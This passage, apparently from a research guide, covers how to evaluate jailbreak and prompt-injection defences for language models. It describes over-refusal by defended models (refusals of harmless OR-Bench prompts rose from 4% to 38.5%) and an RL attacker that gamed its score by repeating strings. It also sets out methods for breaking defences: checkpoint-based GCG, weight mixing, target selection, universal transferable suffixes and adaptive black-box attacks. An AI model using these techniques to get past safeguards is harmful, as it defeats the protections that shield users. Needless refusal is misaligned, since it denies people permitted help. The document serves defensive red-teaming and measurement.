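One change was to the optimiser, because the original attack was very sensitive to its learning rate. The original used plain gradient descent, which moves each input number by the learning rate times the gradient. The new version used only the gradient's sign, so each number moved by the learning rate itself. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a gradient of 0.0001, plain gradient descent moves the number by 0.0000001, while the sign-based version moves it by 0.001. A defence that shrinks the gradients therefore nearly stops the original attack but doesn't slow the new one. ADC's tuned settings may have failed on other models for a similar reason.

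Zou and colleagues had used embedding attacks as a stand-in for the worst case, and had said that their method removes a model's ability to produce harmful output. The 100% result contradicts that claim, because the ability was still there. It doesn't show that any text could bring that ability out, so the GCG result of 2.5% remains valid. Zou and colleagues had already described embedding attacks as "an unrealistically strong threat model", and they are right about models behind an ordinary interface.

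### Other targets and an internal objective

The research group Confirm Labs tested circuit breakers with text in the same month. In *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, they point out that the original evaluation relied on attacks that try to make the model begin with an opening such as "Sure, here are instructions". They targeted the first line of an actual answer instead, succeeded with the fourth target they tried, and found the model moderately vulnerable.

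A reader objected that the researchers had chosen the target on a single request and then tested it on the same one. One of the researchers replied that a working target had been very easy to find. Another reader added that a single case can count against a defence meant to hold up in the worst case. That is fair, but a benchmark builder can't work out from a single case whether the ASR should be 3% or 90%.

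Measurements on ordinary models help explain why the target matters so much. In *FLRT*, Thompson and Sklar (2024) found that Llama-3-8B gave "Here" a probability of about 4 in a million as the first word of its response to a harmful request, and "Sure" a probability of about 8 in a thousand trillion. The first word therefore adds 12.4 to the token-forcing loss if it is "Here" and 32.5 if it is "Sure". An attack that targets "Sure" has to do a lot of extra work to force a word that a harmful answer doesn't need.

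They also found that the loss could reach nearly zero without a jailbreak. The optimiser often put part of the target into the prompt, so the model just repeated it. Llama-2 was especially likely to go back to refusing after opening its response this way.

Their alternative attack searches for a prompt that makes the model's internal activations resemble those of a copy that has learned to comply with harmful requests. This is a natural test of circuit breakers, which work by changing those activations. Confirm Labs found the defended model highly vulnerable to the attack, even when the prompt had to read like fluent text. The objection to embedding attacks doesn't apply here, because the attack uses only a prompt.

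The new objective probably explains only part of the attack's success. The full method reached an ASR of over 93% on ordinary models, including Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, but it also used longer prompts than usual and could insert and delete tokens as well as swap them.

Confirm Labs also checked how often the defended model refuses harmless requests. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound suspicious, refusals rose from 4% to 38.5%. Zou and colleagues had measured a much smaller rise, from 2.2% to 6.2%, on WildChat, which contains ordinary chatbot conversations. The two results are compatible because few ordinary prompts resemble harmful ones. Together they suggest that some of the drop in ASR came from the model refusing anything that sounds suspicious more often, even when it is harmless. On a benchmark that tests only harmful requests, this over-refusal would look like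 robustness.

Another reply to the re-tests is that a defence is useful even if it only makes attacks take more compute. One commenter said that if circuit breakers forced attackers to run GCG four times as often for each success, that would be a very strong result. It would be, but an evaluator has to measure the increase with the best available attack on each model. If an attack stalls because of a bad learning rate, the evaluator will overestimate the compute needed to break the defence as well as the difficulty of breaking it.

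### Starting from a defence's own checkpoints

Prompt-injection defences make it easier to tell whether a low ASR is due to the model or to the search, because the target can be harmless and success is easy to judge. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, researchers at Imperial College London tested StruQ and SecAlign, two ways of fine-tuning a model to ignore instructions planted in its input data. The attack succeeded if the model's response began with "Hacked".

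GCG normally starts from a row of exclamation marks and attacks the finished model directly. The researchers' version, Checkpoint-GCG, first finds a suffix that works on the undefended model, which is easy. It then steps through about a hundred checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during the defence's training, and adjusts the suffix at each one until it works again, ending with the finished model. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so each adjustment is usually small.

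| Defence and model | GCG, 500 steps | GCG, step budget of Checkpoint-GCG | Checkpoint-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, Llama-3-8B | 26% | 50% | 100% |
| StruQ, Mistral-7B | 88% | 90% | 100% |
| StruQ, Qwen2-1.5B | 48% | 52% | 90% |
| SecAlign, Llama-3-8B | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| SecAlign, Mistral-7B | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| SecAlign, Qwen2-1.5B | 32% | 32% | 84% |

Against SecAlign, the larger step budget added six points at most, while the checkpoints added between 52 and 76. Each figure comes from 50 test prompts, so only the small differences could be noise. In a smaller test with 20 prompts, the attack's success rate rose with the number of checkpoints, from 20% with five to 45% with twelve, 90% with 29 and 100% with 64.

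BEAST, which doesn't use gradients, also improved, from 0% when it attacked the finished SecAlign model directly to 80% when it went through the checkpoints. Neither kind of search could find a working suffix from the usual starting point, so the defence had done more than spoil the gradient.

The attack runs for up to 1,000 steps per checkpoint, but stops early if the best loss hasn't changed by more than 0.00001 in 250 steps. It then carries the best suffix over to the next checkpoint. The researchers chose these limits by experiment and meant them to be conservative. On the SecAlign version of Llama-3, a full attack averaged about 3,100 steps, or roughly two and a half hours at three seconds per step.

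The same stopping rule applied to plain GCG in the middle column, so some of those runs may have ended before using their whole budget. This makes the comparison slightly unfair, but it is unlikely to explain the gap, since plain GCG also failed on most prompts where it ran for thousands of steps.

Other starting points helped much less. On the SecAlign version of Llama-3, starting from a suffix that had worked on another prompt raised plain GCG's success rate from 6% to 16%. Restarting from random strings left it at 6%, but this is weak evidence about restarts, because each run had to stall for 250 steps before the next could begin, and the total budget was 500 steps, which allowed at most two runs.

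### Who could use the checkpoints

Outside attackers normally don't have the developer's checkpoints, but the final suffix still works on the finished model, so the weakness is real.

An attacker with open weights can do almost as well without checkpoints. The researchers created 51 versions of the model by mixing the undefended and defended weights in different proportions, and used these as stepping stones. The attack succeeded on 90% of 20 prompts and took about 1,200 steps on average. It requires both sets of weights, which are often public for open models.

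An attacker who can only send prompts to a model has to find a suffix on another model and hope it transfers. To test this, the researchers used ten training prompts and the SecAlign version of Llama-3 to search for a universal suffix, one that works on many prompts. The suffix succeeded 63.9% of the time on Meta-SecAlign-8B, which Meta built from a newer Llama with a newer version of the defence. Suffixes from the Mistral and Qwen models succeeded 0% of the time on that model, so the risk seems to be limited to closely related models.

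Longer universal suffixes did worse on new prompts:

| Suffix length | ASR on the ten training prompts | ASR on 198 new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 100% | 75.3% |
| 25 tokens | 100% | 64.1% |
| 30 tokens | 100% | 45.5% |

With only ten training prompts, overfitting is a plausible explanation. But each row describes a single suffix, and two 20-token suffixes from different seeds might also differ by ten or twenty points. Using more training prompts and several seeds per length would help to show whether overfitting is the cause. In the meantime, an evaluator who reports universal suffixes should choose the suffix length using prompts that the optimiser hasn't seen.

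### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

The broadest re-test so far is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), in which a group including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked twelve published defences. Some of these add instructions to the prompt, some retrain the model, some filter text with a separate classifier, and some include a hidden check that an injected instruction is likely to disturb. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

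The researchers chose whichever attacks seemed most likely to work on each defence, so they didn't test every attack everywhere.

| Attack | Defences tested | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (GCG) | RPO | 96% |
| Reinforcement learning | RPO, circuit breakers, StruQ, Data Sentinel | 98%, 100%, 100%, and over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| Search guided by a language model | eight prompt-injection defences | 71% for PIGuard, 90% or more for the others |
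| Human competition | the same eight defences | at least one success in every scenario |

In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model generates a prompt, receives the target's response and its score, and generates another prompt. Training then makes the successful approaches more likely. The search attack keeps a pool of prompts and uses a language model to improve the promising ones. Neither attack needs the target's gradients.

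Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work on text directly, but their experiments offer little evidence for or against this view. They ran GCG against only one defence, RPO, which adds an optimised passage to the prompt, and GCG came within two points of the reinforcement learning attack. They didn't try GCG on any defence that changes the model's weights, where hidden gradients are more likely. Gradient attacks can succeed against those defences with a better starting point or a better algorithm, as shown by Checkpoint-GCG and the tuned hybrids that reached 100% on Meta-SecAlign-70B.

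Text attacks have broken Llama-3 models defended with circuit breakers on 2.5%, 11%, 52% or 100% of requests, depending on the attack and the number of attempts. The judges and requests also differed, and the reinforcement-learning attack had 32 sessions of five attempts each per request, so some of the increase comes from extra attempts. Even so, the earliest figure was far below the share of requests that could be broken.

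Humans did better than the automated search, but the margin depends on whether they are counted as a group or individually. Over 500 people took part in the competition, for $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both humans and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares the best of many people with a single run of the search. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The search tended to stop improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 permitted queries, so several shorter runs might have closed some of the gap.

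Skilled people can find weaknesses that a whole set of automated attacks misses. Zou and colleagues had also built Cygnet, a model that combined circuit breakers with other changes and scored 0.0% on every attack except the one on embeddings. In July 2024, a social media user reported breaking it within three hours.

A defence can have a high ASR under a strong attack and still offer some protection. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 75% of the time with no defence and 47% with Spotlighting, which marks the text the model should trust. Nasr and colleagues conclude that such prompt-based defences add no robustness. The results on Gemini 2.5 Pro fit that conclusion, with rates of 100% and 99%, but the 28-point drop on GPT-5 Mini is unlikely to be chance with 80 test cases. A larger search budget might remove the difference, as they expect, but they didn't test that. Evaluators should always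 report the ASR without the defence under the same attack.

The researchers also checked every successful attack by hand, with good reason. While attacking StruQ, their reinforcement-learning system learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. The higher score was not meaningful evidence about the defence.

### A diagnostic order for a low success rate

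These cases suggest investigating a low ASR from a gradient attack by starting with the checks that take the least work and changing one thing at a time.

1. Check the implementation. Run the attack on the undefended model with a harmless target and the same settings. If it does badly there, as the embedding attack did on Llama-3, fix it before drawing any conclusion about the defence.
2. Raise the steps and k together. Either alone can miss an improvement, as it did with the deeply aligned Llama 2.
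3. Change the starting point. Try random restarts, suffixes that worked on other requests and, if the weights are available, checkpoints or mixtures of the defended and undefended models.
4. Change the objective. Try a target that the model is more likely to produce, then one that rewards the whole response or matches internal activations.
5. Try an attack that doesn't use gradients, such as random search, automated rewriting or a skilled person who knows how the defence works.

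At each stage, the evaluator needs to attack only the requests that haven't broken yet. Here is an invented example with 100 requests.

| Stage | Broken so far, undefended | Broken so far, defended |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 70 | 2 |
| Tokenisation fault fixed | 85 | 4 |
| Four times the steps, k = 50 | 98 | 9 |
| Start from a half-defended model | 98 | 41 |
| Judge-based objective | 99 | 44 |
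| Automated rewriting | 100 | 56 |

After the third stage, the defence still looks strong, with 9% against 98%, and many evaluations would end there. The jump to 41% shows that the search had been stuck. The last stage breaks twelve requests that no gradient attack had broken, so a better attack might also break some of the other 44.

The order is meant for finding out why the ASR is low. An evaluator who only needs to know whether a defence can be broken could start with the last stage, because automated rewriting often takes less compute than a long GCG run. The earlier stages would still help explain the result.

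### Signs that a defence only hides its gradients

A defence hides its gradients if working attacks still exist but the gradient no longer helps to find them. This is an old problem in research on image classifiers, and several of the warning signs also apply to text.

- Attacks without gradients overtake attacks with them. In the original circuit-breaker results, GCG beat PAIR on both undefended models and lost to it on both defended ones.
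- An embedding attack with no limit on its vectors stays well below 100%.
- The loss hardly falls from the usual starting point, but a suffix from a slightly different model works after a few more steps.
- Restarts end with very different losses, and only a few of them succeed.
- The gradient stops predicting what a swap will do. The evaluator can test a few hundred random swaps on each model and compare the predicted change in loss with the actual one. If the two are related on the undefended model but not on the defended one, the gradient has lost much of its value.

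No single sign is conclusive. R2D2, the adversarially trained model from HarmBench, also had a far lower ASR under GCG (7.8%) than under PAIR (59.9%). Its training used GCG, so it may simply have learned to resist that attack. The last sign is a direct test of the gradient, so it is more specific than the first.

It also helps to check the loss before concluding that the gradient is the problem. If the loss falls steadily while the ASR stays at zero, as in the TrapSuffix runs, the gradient is working and the objective is more likely the problem.

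### When a low rate deserves belief

A low ASR is most convincing when there is a reason the attack can't work. Nasr and colleagues left out a group of prompt-injection defences that includes CaMeL, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These systems decide which actions to take before they read any untrusted text, so an instruction hidden in that text can't change the plan. This approach suits only some tasks and makes the system less useful. It also protects only the choice of actions, so an attacker might still change the information the system works with.

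Most jailbreak defences have no such argument to support them, so the evidence has to come from failed attacks. A low attack success rate is somewhat credible if the same attacks nearly always succeed on the undefended model, if the rate stays low through all five stages of the diagnosis, and if the defended model still answers harmless requests. The people running the attacks should also know how the defence works and have a reason to want to break it, which developers testing their own defence often lack.

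An embedding attack that succeeds 100% of the time can make a low success rate for text attacks more credible, because it shows that the evaluator's gradients and code work. Any claim of robustness must then be limited to text attacks, which is a serious limitation for an open-weight model.

A claim about a defence also holds only under the rules of the test. A defence that works only while the chat template is in place, like one in the Purple Problem, protects a hosted model but not one that people can download.

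Sampling error also makes a measured success rate of zero uncertain. If an attack fails on all 200 requests in a test, its true success rate on similar requests could still be about 1.5%. With 50 requests, it could be almost 6%. These margins don't account for a better attack, which made a far larger difference against circuit breakers.

A developer can also make the more modest claim that the defence increases the computation an attack needs. Nasr and colleagues are sceptical of this claim if an attack needs only a day on a cluster of graphics processors, because an attacker can manage that, whereas breaking good encryption takes more computation than anyone has. They are right about determined attackers, but many people who try jailbreaks will not spend a day of cluster time on one request. A measured increase is therefore still worth reporting if the developer doesn't present it as proof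 that the model is safe.

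## Setting a budget, running the benchmark and reporting it

To measure how much harder a defence makes an attack, an evaluator needs a unit of effort that suits every attack method. FLOPs work because they cover both searching for an attack and generating responses, along with the compute used by the judge and any helper model. Step counts aren't comparable, because a step takes much more compute in some attacks than in others. Query counts miss most of GCG's search, which it does without generating a response.

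### One budget for every setting

More steps, longer suffixes, extra restarts, repeated responses and tuning can all raise an attack's success rate, and they all use computation. For a test with Q requests, the total is

B = T + Q · R · [S · c₁ + k · (c₂ + c₃)]

Here T is the compute spent on tuning, R is the number of runs per request, S is the number of steps per run, and k is the number of responses to each final suffix. Each step takes c₁ FLOPs, each response c₂ and each judge verdict c₃. A longer suffix raises c₁.

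If the rules limit only S, a researcher can strengthen a favoured attack by changing R, k or T and still call it a 500-step attack. Limiting B prevents this. Researchers can then divide each attack's share to suit the attack, so GCG would use most of its compute on steps and Best-of-N almost all of it on responses.

### Risk-compute curves

In *Risk Under Pressure* (June 2026), Ehghaghi and colleagues replace the single success rate with a curve. For each number of steps λ, they plot the share of requests broken so far, R(λ), against the average compute spent per request, C(λ). The attack on a request stops at its first success. They summarise the curve with two numbers, the compute to 50% risk and the average efficiency (AE):

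C@0.5 = the smallest C(λ) for which R(λ) ≥ 0.5

AE = (1/C_max) · ∫ R dC

Suppose each step takes 100 TFLOPs (a TFLOP is 10¹² FLOPs) and an attack has broken 10%, 30%, 45% and 55% of requests after one, two, three and four steps. The average compute per request is 100 TFLOPs after the first step. Only 90% of requests need a second step, so the average rises to 190 after two steps, 260 after three and 315 after four. The success rate first passes 50% at the fourth step, so C@0.5 is 315 TFLOPs. The area under the curve is about 72, and dividing it by 315 gives an AE of 0.23.

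That figure is the average height of the curve, so it has no unit, but the published efficiencies are in risk per TFLOP. They make sense only if the researchers divided by C_max a second time, which would give 0.0007 per TFLOP in this example.

The researchers tested ten models on HarmBench with GCG, PAIR and JailBroken, an attack that wraps the request in a randomly chosen template. The compute columns show the TFLOPs per request needed to reach 50% risk.

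| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates | GCG's ASR after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3 8B, base | 59 | 11 | 9 | 100% |
| Tulu3 8B, supervised fine-tuning | never | never | 52 | 31% |
| Tulu3 8B, then DPO | 521 | 80 | 41 | 52% |
| Tulu3 8B, then reinforcement learning | 504 | 72 | 26 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 | 16 | 8 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 174 | 34 | 13 | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 | 39 | 23 | 73% |
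| Qwen3 4B | never | 31 | 21 | 36% |
| Qwen3 4B, safety-trained | 189 | 45 | 25 | 67% |
| Qwen3 8B, suffixes from another model | never | – | – | 15% |

Templates needed far less compute than GCG on every model where both reached 50%. Extra safety training made Qwen3 4B somewhat harder to break with PAIR and templates but easier to break with GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because the training used adversarial prompts in ordinary language. A benchmark with only one of these attacks would have shown the model becoming either harder or easier to break, but not both.

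The GCG figures describe a very weak setting, because every attack stopped after ten steps, 2% of GCG's usual 500. By the researchers' formula, a GCG step takes about 13 TFLOPs on the 0.5B model and 183 on the 7B, excluding judging. Attacks on half of the requests therefore succeeded within about two steps on both models, when almost all of the suffix was still the initial exclamation marks. Most of the 20-fold rise in compute occurs because each step takes more compute on the larger model. "Never" in these results means "not within ten steps", and they don't show how well the 7B model would resist a 500-step attack.

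The totals also don't fully match the stated costs. A judge call at the stated length of about 2,000 tokens would use 32 TFLOPs, four times the total for templates on the smallest model. The figure of 59 for GCG on the Tulu3 base model is lower than the formula gives for a single step. The ranking of the attacks is more reliable than the absolute numbers.

The curves are still a good way to report results, with two changes. The evaluator should end every curve at the same number of FLOPs, because ten GCG steps use far more compute than ten templates. For strong defences, the evaluator should set the success threshold below 50%. If the best attack succeeds on 9% of requests, C@0.5 is infinite for every attack, while C@0.05 can still differ between them.

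### Choosing and splitting the requests

Many older request sets include questions that a model may reasonably answer. *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a bot that posts hate speech. Without the word "hate", the request is an ordinary programming question, but the answer would still help someone spread hate. Attacks that rephrase requests can therefore score well on such sets without getting past any safeguard.

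ClearHarm contains 179 requests about weapons, including malicious code, that are useful only for causing harm. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote them under the direction of Hollinsworth and colleagues. They say that many jailbreaks that look effective on older sets were much less helpful on ClearHarm, but they gave no figures at release. Because ClearHarm covers only weapons, it works best alongside a broader set such as HarmBench, with each scored separately. A low score can also mean that the model doesn't know the answer, so the evaluator should test a version of the model without safety training if one is available.

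The choice between the two standard sets seems to matter less for ranking models. Ehghaghi and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.96 between attack success rates on HarmBench and JailbreakBench, although the two sets share some requests. The rates themselves can differ more. The transferred suffixes in the last row of the table succeeded 15% of the time on HarmBench and 6% on JailbreakBench.

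The builder should set the tuning requests aside before running any attack. A sensible split takes the same share from every category, such as six of the ten requests in each JailbreakBench category for tuning and four for the final test. The evaluator can tune on each defended model to compare defences, but claiming that one attack is generally better than another also requires models that nobody used for tuning.

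### From the pilot to the final score

The rest of the procedure has seven steps.

1. Run a pilot on the tuning requests to find useful ranges for steps, suffix length and restarts.
2. Tune every attack with the same amount of compute, and keep its default settings as one of the candidates.
3. Freeze the settings, the judge, its threshold and the rule for choosing the final prompt before running anything on the test requests.
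4. Run each attack on each test request with at least three random seeds.
5. Draw enough responses to score the results at several values of k, such as 1, 10 and 50.
6. Count a request as broken in the worst-case score if any attack broke it.
7. Check flagged responses by hand, and correct the scores.

The sixth step combines attacks request by request. If GCG breaks 30 of 100 requests and PAIR breaks 25, with 12 in common, the worst-case score is 43%. Taking the higher of the two rates would give only 30%. Judge errors also add up across attacks, so the hand check matters most for this combined score.

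An example from Ehghaghi and colleagues shows what the hand check can catch. The original request was about downloading pirated files without getting caught. By the tenth attempt, PAIR had turned it into a question about sharing open-source software efficiently, but the judge still marked the harmless answer as unsafe. A judge should always be given the original request. This one was given the rewritten prompt instead, so it couldn't detect that the subject had changed.

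### A worked budget for 100 requests

In this example, an evaluator attacks a model with 8 billion parameters on 100 test requests, using GCG with 500 steps and 512 candidates per step. If the request, suffix and target total 100 tokens, one run takes 4.1×10¹⁷ FLOPs. The evaluator plans three runs per request from different seeds and samples 50 responses of 256 tokens for each final suffix. A judge, also with 8 billion parameters, reads 1,000 tokens per response. Before the test runs, the evaluator tries ten settings on 20 tuning requests with one run each.

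| Part | Amount | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | 200 runs | 8.2×10¹⁹ |
| Search on the test requests | 300 runs | 1.24×10²⁰ |
| Generating responses | 15,000 responses | 6.1×10¹⁶ |
| Judging | 15,000 verdicts | 2.4×10¹⁷ |
| Total | | 2.06×10²⁰ |

Tuning takes 40% of the total, although few papers report it. Sampling and judging together take about 0.15%. Mazeika and colleagues measured 20 minutes per run on a slightly smaller model. At that rate, the 500 runs would take one A100 about a week.

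Timing a single run first is useful because running times vary with the task. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, needed about 1.5 hours per GCG run on a newer H200 processor, although each run tested fewer than the usual 256,000 candidates. Their target was an agent that uses tools, which has much more text in its prompt.

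Suppose the budget halves to 1.03×10²⁰ FLOPs. Cutting the responses from 50 to 25 would save less than 0.1% and could lower the measured success rate a lot, so all 50 should stay. Halving the number of test requests would save 6.2×10¹⁹ FLOPs but make every rate less certain.

It is better to start by cutting the compute spent on tuning. The evaluator can run all ten settings for 125 steps and only the best three for the full 500. This reduces tuning to 4.5×10¹⁹ FLOPs, though it may discard settings that start slowly and finish well. The remaining 5.8×10¹⁹ FLOPs allow about 700 steps per test request, down from 1,500. The evaluator can use the pilot to check whether one run of 700 steps or two of 350 works better. The evaluator could also halve the number of candidates, which almost doubles the number of steps that fit in the budget.

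Each defence should get the same limit of 700 attack steps. The budget shouldn't include savings from stopping early, because almost every request to a strongly defended model will use all 700 steps.

Adding a second attack may take very little extra compute. If each PAIR attempt uses about 34 TFLOPs across the attacker, target and judge, then 90 attempts on each of 100 requests take 3.1×10¹⁷ FLOPs, about 0.25% of the compute used by the original GCG search. Even half the budget would be enough for several such attacks.

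### Confidence intervals

The usual 95% interval for a success rate p on n requests is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this formula makes the results of small tests look more certain than they are. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When the measured rate is zero, the formula fails because its interval has no width. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which take a few lines of code.

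| Requests broken out of 100 | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 2 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 10 | 4.1% to 15.9% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 50 | 40.2% to 59.8% | 40.4% to 59.6% |

In these calculations, n is the number of requests. Responses to the same request tend to succeed or fail together, so 50 responses to each of 100 requests don't count as 5,000 independent results. Requests in the same category may also resemble each other, which would make even the Wilson interval somewhat too narrow. Variation across random seeds separately measures how much the result depends on luck in the search.

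When two defences face the same requests, the evaluator should compare them request by request. Suppose an attack breaks 30 of 100 requests under one defence and 20 under another. The Wilson intervals, 22% to 40% and 13% to 29%, overlap. But if 11 requests broke only under the first defence and one broke only under the second, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

### Software and ready-made prompts

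*AdversariaLLM*, the toolbox that fixes several tokenisation faults, is a practical starting point for open-weight models. It includes 12 attacks and comes with JudgeZoo, a package of 13 judges that warns the user when a judge's settings differ from the published ones. *AdversariaLLM* also counts queries, time and FLOPs, and separates the resources used to find a prompt from those used to sample responses to it. It saves every token the model receives, which helps because some chat templates change daily by inserting the current date. It doesn't directly support defences outside the model, such as SmoothLLM, so the evaluator would have to add them.

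A team comparing many models may not be able to run a new attack search on each one. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) instead built a fixed set of attack prompts, JBDistill, in *Jailbreak Distillation*. They ran existing attacks against four small development models and kept 500 of the resulting prompts, preferring those that broke the most models. These prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average on ten other models, compared with 18.4% for plain HarmBench requests and 53.1% for a random selection from the same pool.

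The balanced set, which was built by choosing the best prompts for each request in turn and had a success rate of 73.3%, is a better choice for ranking models than the strongest set. Zhang and colleagues found that 84.4% of model pairs had confidence intervals that didn't overlap on the balanced set, compared with 75.6% on the plain requests and 71.1% on the strongest set. Neither the balanced set nor the strongest set can be used to show that a new defence is strong, because nobody adapted the prompts to that defence and its developers may have trained on them.

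*Black-Box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard attack that adapts to the target. The attack, Indirect Harm Optimization (IHO), trains a language model to write 32-token attack prompts. In each of six cycles, this attacker model writes prompts for a set of requests, a judge scores the target's responses, and the attacker learns to prefer high-scoring prompts to low-scoring ones. The attacker sees only the target's responses, so the target can be a closed model or a whole system with filters.

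A revised version, *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, reports success on 72% of 40 unseen requests against circuit breakers, with up to 512 attempts per request. No other attack in the comparison exceeded 25%, and GCG scored zero. However, the judge that scored these results, StrongREJECT, had also guided the training. The next table adds a judge that was not used in training.

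| Target | StrongREJECT, before and after training | HarmBench judge, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, undefended | 50% → 80% | 88% → 88% |
| Circuit breakers | 25% → 72% | 50% → 60% |
| Adversarial training on activations | 23% → 45% | 33% → 53% |
| Adversarial training on embeddings | 23% → 53% | 28% → 53% |

The gain against circuit breakers falls from 47 points to 10, or four requests out of 40. The gains against the two kinds of adversarial training mostly remain. A human check also found many false successes on the circuit-breaker model. The attack's success rate before training was 36.7% when scored by StrongREJECT, but 11.7% according to the human labels.

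The comparison with other attacks is slightly uneven because the researchers tested many settings for IHO but ran GCG for its usual 500 steps without describing any tuning. The limit of 512 attempts also leaves out IHO's training. If the listed 15,360 training samples are for each cycle, as the algorithm suggests, training used about 1,500 responses per training request. Reusing the trained attacker on many new requests would spread that training over more requests. IHO is a good candidate for a standard benchmark, provided the evaluator counts its training and scores it with a separate judge.

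### Closed and very large models

A fair objection to white-box attacks is that they provide little evidence about closed models or models too large for most researchers to run. An outside evaluator has to rely on transfer from an open model, and the universal suffixes tested on Meta-SecAlign-8B worked only when they came from a closely related model. Hofer and colleagues optimised GCG strings on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models, using only tasks on which the attack had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B.

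| Target | Strings made for one task | Strings made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the source | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The strings kept much of their effectiveness on a model in the same family almost 60 times as large, so size alone didn't stop them. They nearly always failed on other companies' models. Xu and colleagues found a similar divide between older models. A suffix from Vicuna had an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo but low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models.

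A low transfer rate is weak evidence that the target is robust, because other attacks may still work. In Hofer and colleagues' main test, transferred GCG strings succeeded less than 1% of the time on GPT-5. But TAP, in which a language model writes prompts and improves them using the target's responses, succeeded at least once in four independent attempts on 30% of the task pairs.

Suffixes meant to transfer to other models also need their own tuning. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that suffixes transferred better from a more strongly aligned model to a less aligned one than in the other direction. In *AnchorRep* (2026), suffixes with a high loss worked on new requests 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for those with a low loss. That test had only 15 suffixes from five models, so the source model may explain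 part of the difference. Still, an evaluator who wants transferable suffixes should choose them by their success on a separate development model instead of by their loss.

Ehghaghi and colleagues' 15% success rate on Qwen3 8B is weak evidence about transfer. They don't give the success rate of plain requests on that model, and they name one source model in the set-up and a different one in the results. Results on hosted models can also go out of date. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce GCG's early transfer rates that failed on GPT-4 and, to some extent, on PaLM-2, probably because the companies had changed their systems.

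Attacks that need only the target's responses are therefore the better choice for outsiders who test closed models. IHO used an attacker trained on Qwen2.5-32B and succeeded on 92.5% of test requests to GLM-5.3-Flash, a reasoning model behind an interface with an undisclosed filter. The researchers have no results for OpenAI's models because OpenAI suspended their account during early experiments, even though they had a grant for such research. An evaluator should agree on the terms of access before planning such a test.

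*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models and found that attack success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the attacking model was too weak. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini as TAP's attacker, the success rate of its reusable prompts on Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2% to 10.7%.

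The objection is weakest for a closed model's own developer, who has the weights and can run gradient attacks directly. Each step on a 70-billion-parameter model takes about nine times as much compute as in the worked budget. The developer could run the full search on fewer requests and use attacks that need less compute on the rest.

### What a report must state

A single sentence can carry the main result. Here is one with invented numbers: "With up to 1,500 GCG steps and 150 responses per request, the attack broke 9 of 100 requests (95% interval 5% to 16%), compared with 98 of 100 on the undefended model." The rest of the report should let a reader check that sentence and repeat the test:

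- the request sets, the number of test requests, and which requests and models the evaluator used for tuning
- the exact model and defence, the system prompt, chat template, numerical precision and reasoning setting, and the test date for a hosted model
- the attacker's access, the number and position of the tokens it could choose, any fixed text it added, and any filter the prompt had to pass
- every attack's code version and settings, the steps, candidates and runs, the stopping rule, and the way the evaluator chose the final prompt
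- the compute for tuning, searching, sampling and judging, with the cost assumed for a backward pass
- success rates for each attack and for all attacks combined, at k = 1 and at larger values, with the decoding temperature and confidence intervals
- curves of loss and success against compute, and whether success was still rising at the end
- results for the undefended model under the same attacks, for plain requests repeated k times, and for harmless requests
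- the judge, its instructions and threshold, its false-positive rate, whether it also guided the search, and the results of the human check
- for attacks on closed models, whether the evaluator transferred the prompts or optimised them on the target, and which source or attacking model produced them

The threshold belongs on the list because it can greatly change the measured success rate. In the IHO comparison, PAIR with 512 attempts succeeded on 48% of the training requests against circuit breakers when a StrongREJECT score above 0.5 counted as harmful, and on 5% when the threshold was 0.8.
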